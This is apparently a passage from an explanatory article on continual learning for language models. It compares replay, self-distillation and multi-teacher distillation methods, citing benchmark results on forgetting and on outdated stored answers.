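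Choosing the best answers shifts these proportions toward correct ones. Choosing the worst shifts them toward mistakes, so the model trains on its own errors, whereas ordinary replay shows it correct answers. Chen and colleagues add that low-scoring answers tend to be ones to which the model gave a low probability. An answer with a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, while one with a probability of 0.01 has a loss of 4.6 and can cause a much larger update. The test doesn't show how much of the harm came from the answers being wrong and how much from their being unlikely.

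Another version of the method scores answers by the model's own confidence, so it doesn't need correct answers for comparison. Its backward transfer at 1% was about the same, at −2.08. But its accuracy on one set of arithmetic questions was 59.6%, compared with 65.0% for ordinary replay, because the model was sometimes confident in wrong answers and kept training on them.

### The model as its own teacher

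Self-distillation also trains a model on its own answers but gets more information from each one. In self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), a copy of the model serves as the teacher and receives an example solution along with the question. The student receives only the question and writes an answer. Training moves the student's probabilities for each token of that answer toward the teacher's. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), a model trained this way on three skills in sequence kept the earlier ones, while with supervised fine-tuning its performance on them dropped quickly after each switch.

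Chen and colleagues included a version of SDFT in their comparison. Its backward transfer of −1.00 was better than that of On-Policy Replay at 1%. But it scored only 27.8% on meeting summaries, compared with 63.8% for On-Policy Replay, so it may have had less to forget. As they describe it, their version adds the teacher's signal to ordinary supervised fine-tuning, so it may not perform like the original.

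In July 2026, *Denser ≠ Better* reported much worse results for a related method, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO). Its teacher can also see feedback such as error messages, according to *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026), though here it saw a correct solution that the model had found before. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on four subjects in turn. The table gives its average accuracy on ten benchmarks, in percent:

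| After training on | GRPO | SDPO, frozen teacher | SDPO, moving teacher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing yet | 61.6 | 61.6 | 61.6 |
| Math | 64.5 | 64.3 | 60.6 |
| Science | 66.9 | 67.0 | 55.3 |
| Tool use | 69.1 | 59.0 | 0.1 |
| Coding | 69.9 | 52.6 | 0.0 |

With the frozen teacher, SDPO initially learned competition math better than GRPO, reaching 56.4% against GRPO's 44.7%. By the end, SDPO had fallen to 34.4% while GRPO had risen to 57.3%.

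The moving teacher shifted 5% of the way toward the student's weights at every step, and the model collapsed into endlessly repeating the command that puts a box around a final answer. Math and science answers had required that command, but tool use did not. The researchers suggest a feedback loop in which the student overuses a token, the teacher starts to overuse it too, and the student then learns to use it even more.

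The frozen teacher can't have caused such a loop, so the researchers give another reason why its student forgets. A teacher that has seen one solution is biased toward the wording and steps of that solution, even when many others are correct. Training on its outputs therefore moves the student further from the base model than rewarding any correct answer would, as did the labels in the earlier example that always gave the rarer of two correct answers.

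SDPO's learning rate was ten times GRPO's in these experiments, which could explain part of the difference. The study also didn't test SDFT, but it shows that on-policy data alone don't guarantee retention. On a second version of the model, which learned three subjects, average accuracy fell from 51.6% to 11.6% with SDPO and to zero with supervised fine-tuning, but rose to 71.8% with GRPO.

*Learning without Overwriting* (2026), a theoretical paper, reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It represents reasoning as paths through a graph and proves that self-distillation can change a few points on the graph while keeping the old correct paths. Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, drives the probability of old paths toward zero where they conflict with the new task. The proof assumes that the teacher's hints affect only a small part of the graph, and the long, variable solutions in the SDPO experiments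 may not meet that condition.

### The previous model as the teacher for old questions

A teacher is safer for old skills if it has no extra information and stays fixed while the student learns. Qiu (2026), in *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, tested this with a model of 1.5 billion weights that learned logic, math, coding, safety and instruction following in turn. An expert model taught each new subject. For questions from earlier subjects, the teacher was a copy of the student saved at the end of the previous stage.

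Without replay, the final model scored 6.2 points lower on average than one that learned from all five experts together. Replay recovered 5.8 of those points when each earlier subject got seven training steps per stage, but only 3.8 when the earlier subjects shared a fixed number of steps. Keeping only the latest model worked about as well as storing a copy after every stage and using all the copies as teachers at the end, which recovered 5.9 points.

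Replay takes more steps as subjects accumulate. Five subjects need 7 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) = 70 replay steps in total, and ten would need 315. The fixed share per subject also led to a lower score on the newest subject than the shared budget did.

Combining the experts' weights directly, without further training, gave mixed results. A plain average of the five experts scored below every version with replay, but a merging method called TIES scored above every trained model, by more than 3 points when all five experts were available at the end. Qiu points out that the experts all came from the same student and had changed very little, which is the easiest case for merging. When TIES combined the experts one stage at a time, the merged model gave safe responses to only 19.6% of a set of harmful requests.

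### When a stored answer is no longer correct

All these methods rely on old answers still being correct. In the earlier example of an office that has moved, the old address scores zero once someone updates the reward function. The replay rule of Shen and colleagues would count this as forgetting. The question's recent success rate would fall to zero, so the question would get the highest possible weight and the model would rehearse the old address more often. Their experiments avoid this problem because the reward function never changes.

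Scoring the stored answers again with the new reward function would remove the old address. On-Policy Replay writes and scores new answers after every task, so it would also remove it, but only if someone had updated its scoring rule. The version that relies on confidence would probably keep the old address, because the model's confidence in it is high. Qiu's method doesn't score old answers, so the previous model would keep teaching the old address until someone removed the question or supplied a teacher that gave the new one.
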